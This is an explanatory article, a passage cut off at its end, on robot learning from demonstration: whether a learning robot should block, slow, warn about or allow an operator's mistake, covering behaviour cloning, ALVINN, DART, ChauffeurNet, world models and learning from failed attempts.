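# Should a Learning Robot Let Its Operator Make Mistakes? Learning from Demonstration and Hazard Avoidance

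## The choice between watching a mistake and stopping it

Learning from demonstration teaches a robot a task by showing it the task instead of writing a program. A person can push the robot's arm through the motion (kinesthetic teaching, or hand-guiding), drive it by remote control (teleoperation), or do the job while the robot's cameras watch (passive observation). Hand-guiding is the most common method in assembly work, and *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on teaching robots assembly skills, reports that it accounts for 41% of reported methods. It needs no equipment beyond the robot, but it brings the teacher within reach of the machine. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) lists safety as an advantage of teleoperation and passive observation, but not of hand-guiding.

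Suppose a worker is teaching a robot arm to load metal blanks into a press. As she pushes the arm towards the press with her right hand, she sees that the blank has slipped in the gripper and reaches in with her left to straighten it. Her left hand is now between the gripper and the press frame, and her right hand is still pushing the two together. The robot's cameras have detected her left hand, and its software predicts contact in about a second. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists this kind of trapping among the main hazards of industrial robots and warns that people teaching robots may be inside the machine's restricted space when they give a wrong command.

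The worker is the robot's operator, meaning anyone who controls, guides, teaches or works beside it. She is about to make a mistake, an action that fails the operator's own goal or creates a danger the operator did not intend. The robot can block the motion, slow it, warn her, or allow the motion and record what happens. The first three responses are forms of hazard avoidance, which includes any function that warns, slows, blocks or overrides to prevent harm.

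### What each response does to the person and to the data

A block usually comes from a safety filter, which passes the commands it judges safe and stops or replaces the others. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a humanoid robot that an operator controls through a virtual-reality headset to work electrical switches. To prevent the tool from touching a neighbouring switch, the filter compares the operator's command with a model of the scene about fifty times a second and keeps the tool at least 5 cm away. It builds the model beforehand from the robot's head camera. If the tool reaches the 5 cm limit and the operator keeps pushing, the arm returns to its starting pose and waits for a new authorisation. In simulation, 9 of 9 runs with the filter ended safely, against 5 of 9 without it. Nine runs per condition are too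 few to estimate a rate reliably, but the results clearly favour the filter.

If the robot blocked the worker's hand at the press, it would protect her fingers but cut the recording short, and nobody would find out whether she was about to pull her hand back anyway. The learner never observes this hidden outcome, which is what would have happened if the robot had not blocked the action. Liu and colleagues' filter does not learn from its operators, so it doesn't need this information, but a robot that is supposed to learn from the session does.

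A robot can also be wrong to block its operator. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software had a fixed share of authority and repeatedly intervened because of faulty sensor data, with catastrophic results.

Slowing the arm gives the worker more time to get a hand out. An old OSHA directive cites an industry standard that recommended a slow speed of at most 250 mm per second. At that speed the arm takes 0.4 seconds to close the last 10 cm of the gap, which may or may not be enough. The robot still records the demonstration, but the recording now mixes the worker's push with the robot's resistance, and a learner that copies it copies both. This is a mild case of shared control, which combines the person's and the machine's commands.

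Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a blend of two commands can be unsafe even when each command alone would avoid a collision. If the person steers left round a post and the machine steers right, the average goes into the post. They therefore apply the safety filter after blending the commands. Participants in their virtual-reality study reported that the filtered version felt safer and interfered less, and they preferred it overall, so people do not always resent a machine that overrules them.

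A warning leaves the decision with the operator. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* describes a small robot on a table that objected to an order to walk forward because it detected no support ahead. The person promised to catch it, and it stepped off into the person's arms. A recording of such an exchange includes the warning, the answer and the outcome, which is more than it would contain if the robot had blocked the action. But warnings lose their effect if they are often false. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists frequent false alarms among the design features that lead people to break rules.

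If the robot allows the motion and records it, the data are complete, but the worker is exposed to any danger it poses. A failed demonstration is a recorded attempt that did not achieve the task, whether or not it put anyone in danger. A dangerous trial is an action with a real chance of injury or serious damage that somebody allows to continue so that the robot or its designers can learn from it.

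### Why a robot that copies well can still go wrong

What the recording is worth depends on how the robot learns. The simplest method is behaviour cloning: supervised learning that predicts the person's action from the situation. The demonstrations supply $N$ pairs, each a situation $s_i$ (joint angles, camera image) and the action $a_i$ the person took in it. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns situations into actions, and behaviour cloning chooses the policy whose actions differ least, on average, from the person's:

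$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Other versions replace the squared difference with another measure of disagreement, or maximise the probability that the policy gives to the person's actions.

The formula does not account for the outcome of an action. If a failed demonstration goes into the data without a label, the system learns to copy it and treats a hand in the gap as part of the task. To learn from a mistake, the system needs additional information that marks it as a mistake. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) trains a model on the difference between successful and failed demonstrations and uses that difference to select the useful failures. Extending the method to real robots is still future work.

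Averaging demonstrations causes trouble even when all of them are good. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of people who pick up a cup by either the handle or the rim. The average of the two grasps may not hold the cup.

A worse problem appears once the robot acts by itself. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured in the situations the person showed it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case over a task of $T$ steps as $T^2\varepsilon$ wrong actions, compared with the roughly $T\varepsilon$ one would expect if mistakes did not affect later steps. The extra factor of $T$ is there because one wrong action can put the robot in a situation the person never showed, where it has nothing to copy and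 may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task. Engineers call this compounding error. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, the worst case is ten wrong actions per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

Ross and colleagues also show how to limit this extra cost. Suppose the policy's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the robot itself gets into, and that an expert who took over after a single wrong action would end up at most $u$ worse off than if the action had been right. Then the total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small. With $u = 3$, the bound for the hundred-step task is 0.3, compared with 10 under the earlier bound. The useful data therefore come from off-course situations and show recovery, the actions that bring a system back from a bad state to a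 good one. One common source is corrections, in which a person takes over a running robot and the system records the takeover as training data.

Errors can compound faster in robot arms, because they move by continuous amounts and can be slightly wrong at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in some tasks, even ones where the physics damps out disturbances, the error of any simple, smooth imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarged the deviation by a tenth, a hundred steps would multiply it by nearly 14,000. They also find ways to avoid this growth, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that spread widely enough around the ideal path.

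That spread can come from deliberately disturbing the robot instead of from mistakes. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, add small random disturbances while the expert performs the task, so the recording contains many slightly wrong positions and the expert's way back from each. They prove that this avoids exponential growth in errors without calling the expert back for more demonstrations, provided the expert can recover from small pushes. On a simulated running robot, the method did as well as more elaborate schemes that do call the expert back. The result covers only positions near the ideal path, so it guarantees nothing about hazards such as a hand in a press. Randomly shaking a robot arm while a person holds it also carries some risk.

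### What kind of mistake it is, and who pays for it

The worker may have reached into the gap because she forgot that her right hand was still pushing. HSE calls this a slip, an action that does not go as planned, such as operating the wrong switch. Experienced people make slips in familiar tasks, and HSE says that better design makes slips rarer but training cannot eliminate them. An injury would teach this worker nothing new, and blocking the motion would do what she already wanted.

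She may instead believe, wrongly, that the arm stops by itself when a hand comes near. Then she is correctly carrying out a wrong plan. (HSE uses "mistake" only for this kind of error, a narrower use than the one above.) Training does help here, and so might seeing the consequence. A warning may well fail, because a person with a wrong plan has a reason to disbelieve it. HSE describes an operator who expected a tank to take about 30 minutes to fill and did not know that someone had fitted a wider pipe. He disregarded the high-level alarms because he thought the tank still had plenty of room, and it overflowed.

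An operator may know the rule is to stop the arm first, but skip that step because everyone on the line does. This is a violation, a deliberate departure from a rule, usually to get the work done. HSE cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought that work could not finish on time if everybody followed all the rules. Routine violations are bad training data for behaviour cloning because they appear in many demonstrations and look exactly like the correct method.

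The operator may also be making no mistake. The arm may have a mechanical stop that leaves ample room for a hand, and she may know it. Her choice would then be unusual but valid, like the robot's step off the table, which was reasonable because somebody stood ready to catch it. If the robot blocks her in this case, it spoils the task and keeps a good technique out of the data. The camera image is the same in all four cases, and working out which one the robot faces is a hard problem.

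A wrong guess can also harm the operator, a bystander or a later user. The operator is the most exposed, but she knows she is working with a robot and might agree to some risk. A bystander, such as the colleague at the next bench, has agreed to nothing, and the later user has no say in how the robot was trained. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) insist that people must be protected both while the robot learns and while it works afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with factory safety assessments, which are designed for tasks that are settled before the robot starts. Protecting people in one phase can also conflict with protecting them in the other. Blocking every mistake protects the operator today but may leave the later user with a robot that has no experience of things going wrong. Allowing a dangerous trial shifts risk from the later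 user to the person in the room.

Most failures involve no such trade-off. A robot that drops a wooden block in an empty laboratory loses a few seconds, and it can drop the block a thousand times. Much of the case for learning from mistakes rests on harmless failures like this one, so it does not carry over to the press. Eder and colleagues likewise hold that trial-and-error learning has to include undesirable actions, and that this "cannot be tolerated" where people work close to the robot. Even harmless failures have limited value by themselves. *Physical AI* notes that if a robot's logs contain no successful insertion of a cup, further failed attempts may never reveal the right adjustment.

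### The two positions

Simchowitz and colleagues give a theoretical reason to let mistakes happen. They prove that when the physics of a task can be unstable, as in balancing something that tends to fall, there are cases where no method that learns only from an expert's normal performance avoids exponential error. Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2024) report in *ILeSiA* that demonstrations often cover only successful cases, which leaves robots poor at recognising faults. Blocking also hides the filter's own errors. A filter that stopped a hundred real injuries leaves much the same log as one that stopped ten injuries and ninety harmless reaches, and designers cannot tell which they have built unless some of the doubtful reaches go ahead. Meanwhile, operators learn to work around the filter, and later users inherit its errors.

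The argument for intervening starts from the fact that the robot has foreseen this injury to this person, with a second to spare and the means to prevent it. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* argues that a machine should detect the harm its actions could cause and avoid it, or refuse the instruction if it cannot. A robot that withholds the stop to collect data is experimenting on the worker, most likely without her consent. HSE advises designers to build systems that tolerate errors, because people will err however well trained and motivated they are. A robot that lets a foreseen error cause an injury does the opposite. The same information is also usually available elsewhere. Whether one trial could ever be worth an injury depends on the odds and on what else could teach the same lesson, and engineers can close a press on a dummy hand as often as they like.

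## The car that learned to recover without its driver swerving

Driving poses the press worker's problem at higher speed. A learner has to find out what to do when things go wrong, but the obvious way to show it can kill somebody. Dean Pomerleau faced this problem around 1990 at Carnegie Mellon University while building ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van by watching a person drive. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) reports that ALVINN could learn a road in under five minutes and then drive at up to 55 miles per hour.

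The network was tiny by today's standards. It took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, passed it through four or five intermediate units, and ended in 30 output units that stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It learned by plain behaviour cloning, with the image as the situation and the driver's steering at that moment as the action to copy.

A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so none of the training images showed how to get back there. Once the van drove itself and drifted, its errors could compound. Pomerleau ran into this problem nearly two decades before Ross and colleagues published their bound.

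### Why the driver did not swerve

Pomerleau's first idea was to have the driver swerve on purpose so that the network could learn how to return to the lane. Somebody would have had to switch learning off while the van left the lane and on again as it came back, or the network would also have learned to drive off the road. Pomerleau wanted to avoid that much manual work. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different circumstances before the network learned a general rule, which would have taken a long time and been dangerous in traffic.

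Only the last of these reasons concerns safety. The others would have been reasons not to swerve even on an empty road. Pomerleau therefore gave up little by choosing the safer method, and the case is weak evidence about what to do when a robot would learn more from the dangerous one.

### Fifteen images from one

Instead, Pomerleau had the software work out what the camera would have seen if the van had been shifted sideways by a random distance of up to 0.6 m and rotated by a random angle of up to 6 degrees. For each pixel of the new image, the software traced a line from the imagined camera to the ground, found where that patch of ground appeared in the real image, and copied the value across. It made 14 new images from each real one, giving 15 examples in total. The method assumes flat ground, which is nearly true of most roads.

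Each new image also needed a new steering label, since the driver's actual steering was right only for the van's actual position. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point in the middle of the road a distance $l$ ahead, about as far as the van would travel in two to three seconds. The correct steering from the imagined position is then the arc that leads to the same point. If the driver's own arc has radius $r_p$, and the software moves the van sideways by $s$ and turns it by $\theta$, the new radius $r$ follows in three steps:

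$$d_p = r_p - \sqrt{r_p^2 - l^2}, \qquad d = \cos\theta\,(d_p + s + l\tan\theta), \qquad r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

Here $d_p$ is how far the van would miss the point by if it drove straight on from its real position, and $d$ is how far it would miss by if it drove straight on from the imagined one.

Suppose the driver is going straight along a straight road at 15 m/s, so $d_p = 0$, and the software looks two seconds ahead, so $l = 30$ m. The software generates an image as if the van were 0.6 m farther right and turned 6 degrees to the right, the largest change it allows. Then $d = 0.995 \times (0.6 + 3.15) \approx 3.73$ m, and $r \approx 122$ m. The new image gets the label "steer left on a 122 m arc", although the driver never turned the wheel. With the shift alone, the radius would be about 750 m, a very slight turn.

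The rule is a fair imitation of people. Pomerleau, in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, cites measurements of drivers at 50 km/h who were one metre off their line and steered back on arcs of between 511 and 1,194 m. Looking 2.3 seconds ahead, the formula gives about 511 m, at the sharp end of that range. (The chapter prints 594 m, which does not follow from its own formula.)

These recoveries came from the formula, without anyone demonstrating them. This was possible because the geometry of a lane determines the right action.

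When the software simulated a camera shifted to the right, it had to fill in a strip of ground that the real camera never saw. At first it copied the nearest visible patch of ground, which smeared the painted lane line sideways at the edge of the image. The length of the smear depended on the size of the shift, and so did the correct steering, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It then drove badly on real roads, where there were no smears. In the second version, the software filled each missing pixel by following a line parallel to the van's heading, the direction in which road edges and lane markings usually run.

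Pomerleau trained one network with each version on the same two-lane road and tested both on 100 other images. The average steering error was 3.5 of the 30 output units with the first version and 2.2 with the second. The improvement came entirely from making the invented part of the picture look more like a road.

### The driver's own mistakes

ALVINN kept a buffer of 200 images and trained on all of them in every cycle, so that a long straight stretch would not make it forget how to take curves. Each cycle replaced 15 old images with new ones. Dropping the oldest would fill the buffer with right turns during a long right turn. Pomerleau tried dropping the images that the network already handled best.

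This went wrong whenever the driver's attention lapsed. An image with a wrong steering label is hard to fit, so it stayed in the buffer until the network learned to copy the error. Dropping the worst-fitting images instead would have removed rare but correct examples along with the errors, because the network could not distinguish between them. Similarly, the robot at the press cannot distinguish a slip from an unusual but valid technique.

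As Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the software replaced the ten images with the lowest error in each cycle. It also replaced five at random, so that the driver's momentary errors would eventually disappear from the buffer. This happened slowly, since a bad image had about a one-in-four chance of surviving 50 cycles of random replacement, roughly a whole training session. Each lapse also put fifteen bad images in the buffer, because the software computed the labels of the shifted copies from the driver's wrong steering. About four of them would still be there at the end. That is tolerable for a rare lapse, but a habitual error would survive because the driver keeps supplying it.

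Pomerleau later found a simpler rule for choosing which image in the buffer to replace. He picked the one whose replacement would bring the average steering direction closest to straight ahead. To test the whole method, he trained three networks on 150 m of bicycle path that ended in a long right turn, then had them drive a different 100 m at 4 miles per hour. The network trained only on raw images soon ran off the right side. The one also trained on shifted images finished the course, but it drove 29 cm right of centre on average, with a standard deviation of 63 cm. The third, trained with both shifted images and the buffer, also finished, with an average offset under 3 cm and a standard deviation of 15 cm. The test covered only one short path.

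### DART: disturbing the person's commands

No simple formula gives the right recovery for a robot arm that is reaching past bottles and boxes in a cupboard, so a person has to show it. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, found a way to get such demonstrations without asking anyone to make mistakes. (The name stands for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories.) Like the later method of Zhang and colleagues, DART adds small random disturbances during the demonstration, in this case to the commands that a person sends by remote control. The algorithm runs as follows:

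1. The person gives some demonstrations, with an initial level of disturbance or none.
2. The robot learns a policy from them by behaviour cloning.
3. Software compares the policy's actions with the person's in the recorded situations, and measures how large the disagreement is and in which directions it lies.
4. It scales that measurement to a guess about how wrong the finished robot will be, and uses the result as the new disturbance.
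5. The person gives more demonstrations under this disturbance, and the cycle repeats with all the data pooled.

In symbols, with $\hat\pi$ for the robot's policy, $\pi^*$ for the person's and $E$ for the average over demonstrations of $T$ steps, the third and fourth steps are

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,E\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\!\top}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

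The software draws the disturbances from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and $\alpha$ is a guess at the trained robot's total squared error. The aim is for the person to practise recovering from the errors this robot is likely to make.

DART also avoids the first problem Pomerleau raised with swerving. The software adds the disturbance to each command itself, so it can train the robot only on the person's part, and nobody has to switch learning on and off.

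Laskey and colleagues had four people teach a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle among other groceries. Each gave ten ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49% of tests and DART in 79%. DART's success rate fell to 72% with a stronger disturbance, which Laskey and colleagues suspect was too much for the teachers. With only four teachers, though, the drop could easily be chance.

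On a simulated humanoid, DART ended up performing as well as DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues in which the robot runs its own half-trained policy while an expert labels what it should have done. During training, DART's disturbances lowered the expert's score by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran scored over 80% below the expert. On a real robot, that gap would probably mean many falls.

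Larger disturbances make the method less safe, but the formula sets their size by the robot's inaccuracy, without regard to what is nearby. In the grocery experiment, the better setting tripled the measured variance. If the policy was typically off by 1 cm in some direction, the disturbance would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 cm, and about one step in 250 would bring a push of more than 5 cm, the entire clearance that Liu and colleagues' filter kept from the neighbouring switch. A push of this size among groceries knocks over a bottle, but beside a press it could close the gap on the worker's hand. In the simulations, equal noise in every direction also led to policies that were unsafe when they later ran.

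### Invented collisions

At the self-driving car company Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving, some 30 million examples and far more data than ALVINN had. They found that pure imitation still was not enough. The network would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. More good driving would not have helped much, since good drivers do not show what a collision looks like.

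The network's input was a map-like view from above, with other road users shown as boxes, rather than camera images. This made mistakes easy to simulate. The software took a recorded stretch of driving, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. It discarded paths with turns too sharp to drive, but kept those that hit another car or left the road.

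A network that simply copied these paths would learn to crash. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the invented examples a tenth of the weight of real ones and added penalties, including one for collisions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,\mathrm{Obj}(x,y)$$

$B(x,y)$ is the probability the network gives to its own car covering the point $(x,y)$ in the $W \times H$ picture, and $\mathrm{Obj}(x,y)$ is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. The penalty grows as the two overlap more. For a random half of the examples, they also switched off the reward for imitation, so that only the penalties and other signals from the surroundings counted.

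They tested the versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. The plain imitator never recovered when it started off-centre on a curve. With the invented paths added, it recovered in half the cases, and the full method recovered in all of them. With the parked car, the full method crashed in 10% of cases, while every other version crashed about half the time, including the one with the invented paths but no penalties. So the invented mistakes were of limited use without penalties to mark them as mistakes. The full method was not better in every situation. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to squeeze past and clipped the edge of the road.

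The plain imitation model also predicted the human driver's path more accurately on ordinary recorded driving, even though it drove much worse and crashed. Judging the two models by how well they copied the driver would therefore have favored the worse one.

### Where a simulated mistake is too unlike a real one

Pomerleau first trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road images from a generator with nearly 200 adjustable settings, after which it could follow a 400 m path through a wooded part of the campus. But when the artificial roads were less curved than the real one, the network had trouble with a sharp bend. Pomerleau judged that a generator for multi-lane roads would be too complex, so he switched to real images.

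Shifting the images simulated new positions for the van but not new hazards beside it, because every image showed the same stretch of road. One network trained beside a grass verge and learned to steer by the size of the dark patch in the corner of the image. When a guardrail appeared there instead, its steering went badly wrong. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes another network that steered by a ditch on its right and swerved erratically when it drove the same road in the other direction.

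Simulation is far richer today, and it works best when the robot only needs to recognise danger. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) set out to teach a household robot chores, such as loading an oven, from one video of a person. Teaching it on real hardware which actions lead to collisions or dropped objects would have been dangerous, so they trained a separate predictor for each type of failure in simulation. When the real robot copied the person's motion directly, 13.4% of its actions were unsafe, compared with 0.5% when the predictors checked each action first. The predictors also raised false alarms, and on some steps the unchecked robot got further. They cover only the types of failure that somebody listed beforehand, in scenes similar to the simulated ones, so there would be no predictor for a hand in a press unless a designer had thought of it.

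Engineers increasingly replace hand-built simulators with world models, neural networks that learn from video to predict what the cameras would show after a given action. Waymo (2026) uses one to generate events that its cars almost never meet, such as a truck facing the wrong way across the road, and to replay a real drive along a different route. Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene fail when the new route is too far from the old one, because the cameras never recorded what lies there. ALVINN's missing strip of ground was the same problem on a smaller scale. A world model fills the gap with plausible scenery, but the smeared lane line raises the question of what else a network might learn from invented parts of an image.

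World models often get failures wrong because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *World Models Dream of Success* that these models tend to predict success whatever the robot does, so a robot that practised in one would learn that failing actions work. On one set of simulated tasks, a model trained on the official data gave high scores to 80% of the actions that failed. On a real arm that moved cups, a model trained only on successes predicted something closer to success for 90% of the failures.

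Their remedy resembles Pomerleau's shifted images, but adds a step. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions by different amounts (such as too weak a grip or too early a release), and ran the altered actions in a simulator or on the robot to see what happened. Training on the results cut the two figures to an average of 38% and to 33%. With equal numbers of failures, altered demonstrations also taught the model to separate success from failure much better than new failures from the robot's own attempts did, with a score gap between successes and failures of 0.124 compared with 0.014. However, the training also made the model in their main comparison wrongly predict failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%, and it barely helped on a set of longer tasks.

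*Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) follows the same approach on a larger scale, with 62,000 simulated grasps made by shifting, turning or mistiming good ones. Training on them cut the error in predicting where the object would go by 28%, and predictions also improved on video of real robots. But *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and still found substantial gaps in how well they reproduce the way robots fail and the stage of a task at which they fail. These gaps matter most when people use a world model to decide whether a robot is ready to work around people.

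In the cup experiments, Xu and colleagues could run the altered action on the real arm because the worst outcome was a dropped cup. Nobody can check a simulated crush injury that way. Measuring the force on a dummy hand is a partial check, and probably a good one for whether the gap closes.

People's reactions are harder to check. Waymo's engineers can set how other road users behave in a simulated scene, so whether another driver brakes is up to them. A simulated press would have the same weakness. It could close on the worker's hand from every angle, but whether she pulled back in time would depend on what its designers had assumed about her.

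## Robot arms taught by failed attempts

When a person fails at a task, the recording shows what she did, so researchers don't have to assume it. Teaching sessions produce plenty of failures, but researchers usually throw them away. For a hard task, such as swinging a ball on a string into a cup, they pay an expert or practise until they can demonstrate it themselves, and they seldom report how long that took. In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), Grollman and Billard asked what a robot could learn from the failures alone. They worked at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, and the paper extended their earlier *Donut as I do* (2011).

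They give three reasons why a robot can learn from failed attempts. A failure shows what not to do. It also shows roughly what the person thought success would look like, so the right action is probably nearby. If the person fails several times, the differences between the attempts suggest how widely to search.

Grollman and Billard consider only "non-catastrophic" failures. Their method cannot distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones, so whoever chooses the task has to exclude the dangerous ones.

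### A distribution with a hole in the middle

The person guides the arm by hand through the task and fails, and the robot records the angle and speed of its joint. From the recordings it builds a model that gives an average speed and a spread for each angle. If the attempts had succeeded, the robot would simply move at the average speed. Because they failed, it should choose a speed near the average but not the average itself. Grollman and Billard get this by subtracting one bell curve from another:

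$$D(v) = g\,N\!\left(v;\, m,\, S/a^2\right) - (g-1)\,N\!\left(v;\, m,\, S/b^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is a possible speed, $m$ is the person's average speed at that angle, $S$ is the variance of her speeds there, and $N$ is the ordinary bell curve. $g$ is greater than 1 (they use 2). Because $a$ is smaller than $b$, the second curve is narrower than the first, and subtracting it lowers the middle. In two dimensions the result looks like a ring, so they called it the donut distribution.

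With one joint and $g = 2$, the donut's height at the average speed is $2a - b$ times that of the ordinary bell curve, so it falls to zero when $b = 2a$. Suppose the person moved the joint at 40 degrees per second on average, with a standard deviation of 5. In Grollman and Billard's illustration, the peaks are at most three standard deviations from the average. At that limit, $a$ is about 0.32 and $b$ about 0.64, so the robot never picks 40, and its most likely choices are 25 and 55. At the other extreme, with $a$ about 1.35 and $b$ about 1.70, the peak is back at 40 and the robot copies the person.

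A number $e$ between 0 and 1 sets the position between these extremes:

$$e = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + V}$$

$V$ is the variance of the person's attempts at that point in the movement. Where her attempts agree, $V$ is close to zero and the robot copies her. Where they disagree, $e$ approaches 1 and the robot tries speeds further from hers. Variance depends on the unit of measurement, so $e$ does too. A standard deviation of 5 degrees per second gives $e = 0.96$, but the same spread in radians per second gives less than 0.01. Unless somebody rescales the data first, the choice of unit determines whether the robot explores or copies.

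The robot moves at the most likely speed and starts its search for the next speed from there, which keeps the motion smooth. If the run fails, the robot adds it to the recordings, refits the model and tries again.

The donut is symmetrical, so the robot is as likely to try 55 degrees per second as 25. That is harmless if the worst outcome is a toppled foam block. If a hand were in the way, the faster speed would be much worse, but the formula would still make both speeds equally likely.

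### Two tasks with one joint

In the first task, a foam block sat at the edge of a table with one side sticking out, and the arm had to flip it up on end from below. The arm could not do this while staying in contact with the block, so it had to throw the block slightly, and throwing too hard toppled it. In the second task, the arm hit a small catapult to launch a ball into a basket on the opposite wall. Both tasks depend on getting the speed right at one moment, so random movements would rarely succeed.

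For each task, the robot started from two failed attempts by a member of the laboratory. It had no score for its own attempts and kept trying until one worked. On average, it needed 4.2 trials to stand the block up, over ten sets of starting attempts, and 6.7 to land the ball in the basket, over three sets. Including the person's two, that is about five failures for the block and eight for the basket.

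Grollman and Billard also gave the robot a score for each attempt and compared the donut with PoWER, a standard method that averages past attempts, weighted by their scores.

| Average tries until success | Block | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, no score | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, with score | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| PoWER, with score | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| People | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The donut got no help from the score. The donut's averages were a little better than PoWER's, but Grollman and Billard accept that the difference may not be significant. Its advantage in consistency was clearer, with a spread of 0.6 trials on the basket task against 5.3 for PoWER. In EPFL's *When robots learn from our mistakes*, Grollman says the approach lets a robot learn more quickly and outperform the human. That is true of the block task, but people learned the basket task in about half as many tries as the robot.

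The claim that the robot learns "from failures alone" also needs qualifying, because the robot stops when it succeeds, so somebody or something has to recognise success. In *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, a report for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ackerman noted that the robot was just trying different things until one worked, and he corrected his post to say that it could not yet infer the overall goal.

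### What happened with more joints

With one joint, the robot never moves far from positions the person has visited. Even with two, it soon reaches positions that none of her attempts covered, where the model's predictions of what she would have done are useless. Nearby donuts can also add up and make a known failure more likely instead of less.

Grollman and Billard therefore switched to a single broad bell curve around all the attempts, with a hole at each failure. They tested it on simulated mini-golf, where the robot had to choose the ball's position and the speed and angle of the stroke, and on an abstract puzzle with one correct answer. Six people supplied the failed attempts.

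Every version did about equally well on the easy tasks, but the results on the hard ones were poor. With one person's attempts, the version with holes needed about 274,000 simulated trials in a difficult case, compared with 13,000 for the same curve without holes. At ten seconds a trial, that would take a real arm a month. With another person's attempts, the holes cut the number from 446 to 135. The best method overall ignored the earlier failures and searched around the person's last attempt.

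With several joints, knowing that people improve as they practise helped more than a list of what had failed. Grollman and Billard suggest that somebody should grade the robot's attempts as better, worse or no change, because the robot cannot tell from more failures alone whether it is getting closer to success.

### Comparing failures with successes

Failures are more useful next to successes, because the difference shows what mattered. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to the goals that would explain it. In its usual form, the designers list features of the task, such as speed or distance from people, and the method finds a weight for each so that a robot pursuing the weighted total would match the demonstrations on average. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), extended this to failed demonstrations.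 They added a term of the form

$$\sum_k w_k z_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on feature $k$ and $z_k$ is the difference between the robot's average on that feature and the average in the failed runs. The term rewards the robot for differing from the failures in ways that matter to the task.

Suppose a robot crosses a busy room. It moves at 1 m/s in both its successful and failed runs, but stays 0.8 m from people on average in the successes and 0.3 m in the failures. If the robot matches the successes, it differs from the failures by 0.5 m in distance and not at all in speed, so the failures add weight to keeping away from people and don't change the weight on speed. The successes alone could not show that the distance mattered, since the robot might have kept it by chance.

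In tests on simulated and real-robot data, this method learned faster and generalised better than one that used only successes, especially when successes were few. But *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) notes that the method requires someone to label each run as a success or a failure, and that the features must be known in advance. The same paper describes the 2011 donut method as needing a person to sort the failures into those that overshot and those that undershot.

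Shiarlis and colleagues also note that in some tasks, failing on purpose may be easier than succeeding. That makes failures an easy source of data where they do no harm.

More recent methods extract more information from each failure. *TW-CRL* (2025) criticises the 2016 method for not fully analysing patterns in the failures, and also uses the timing of events within each run. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) rewards a learner for behaving differently from past failures, and reports that this performs about as well as existing methods.

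### Mistakes that the person put right

A label is less necessary when the person notices and fixes the mistake during the same run. In *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018) wanted disabled people to be able to teach robots household tasks. A wheelchair user may find it hard to recover from a dropped cup, so people taught the robot in a virtual room, using a mouse and keyboard.

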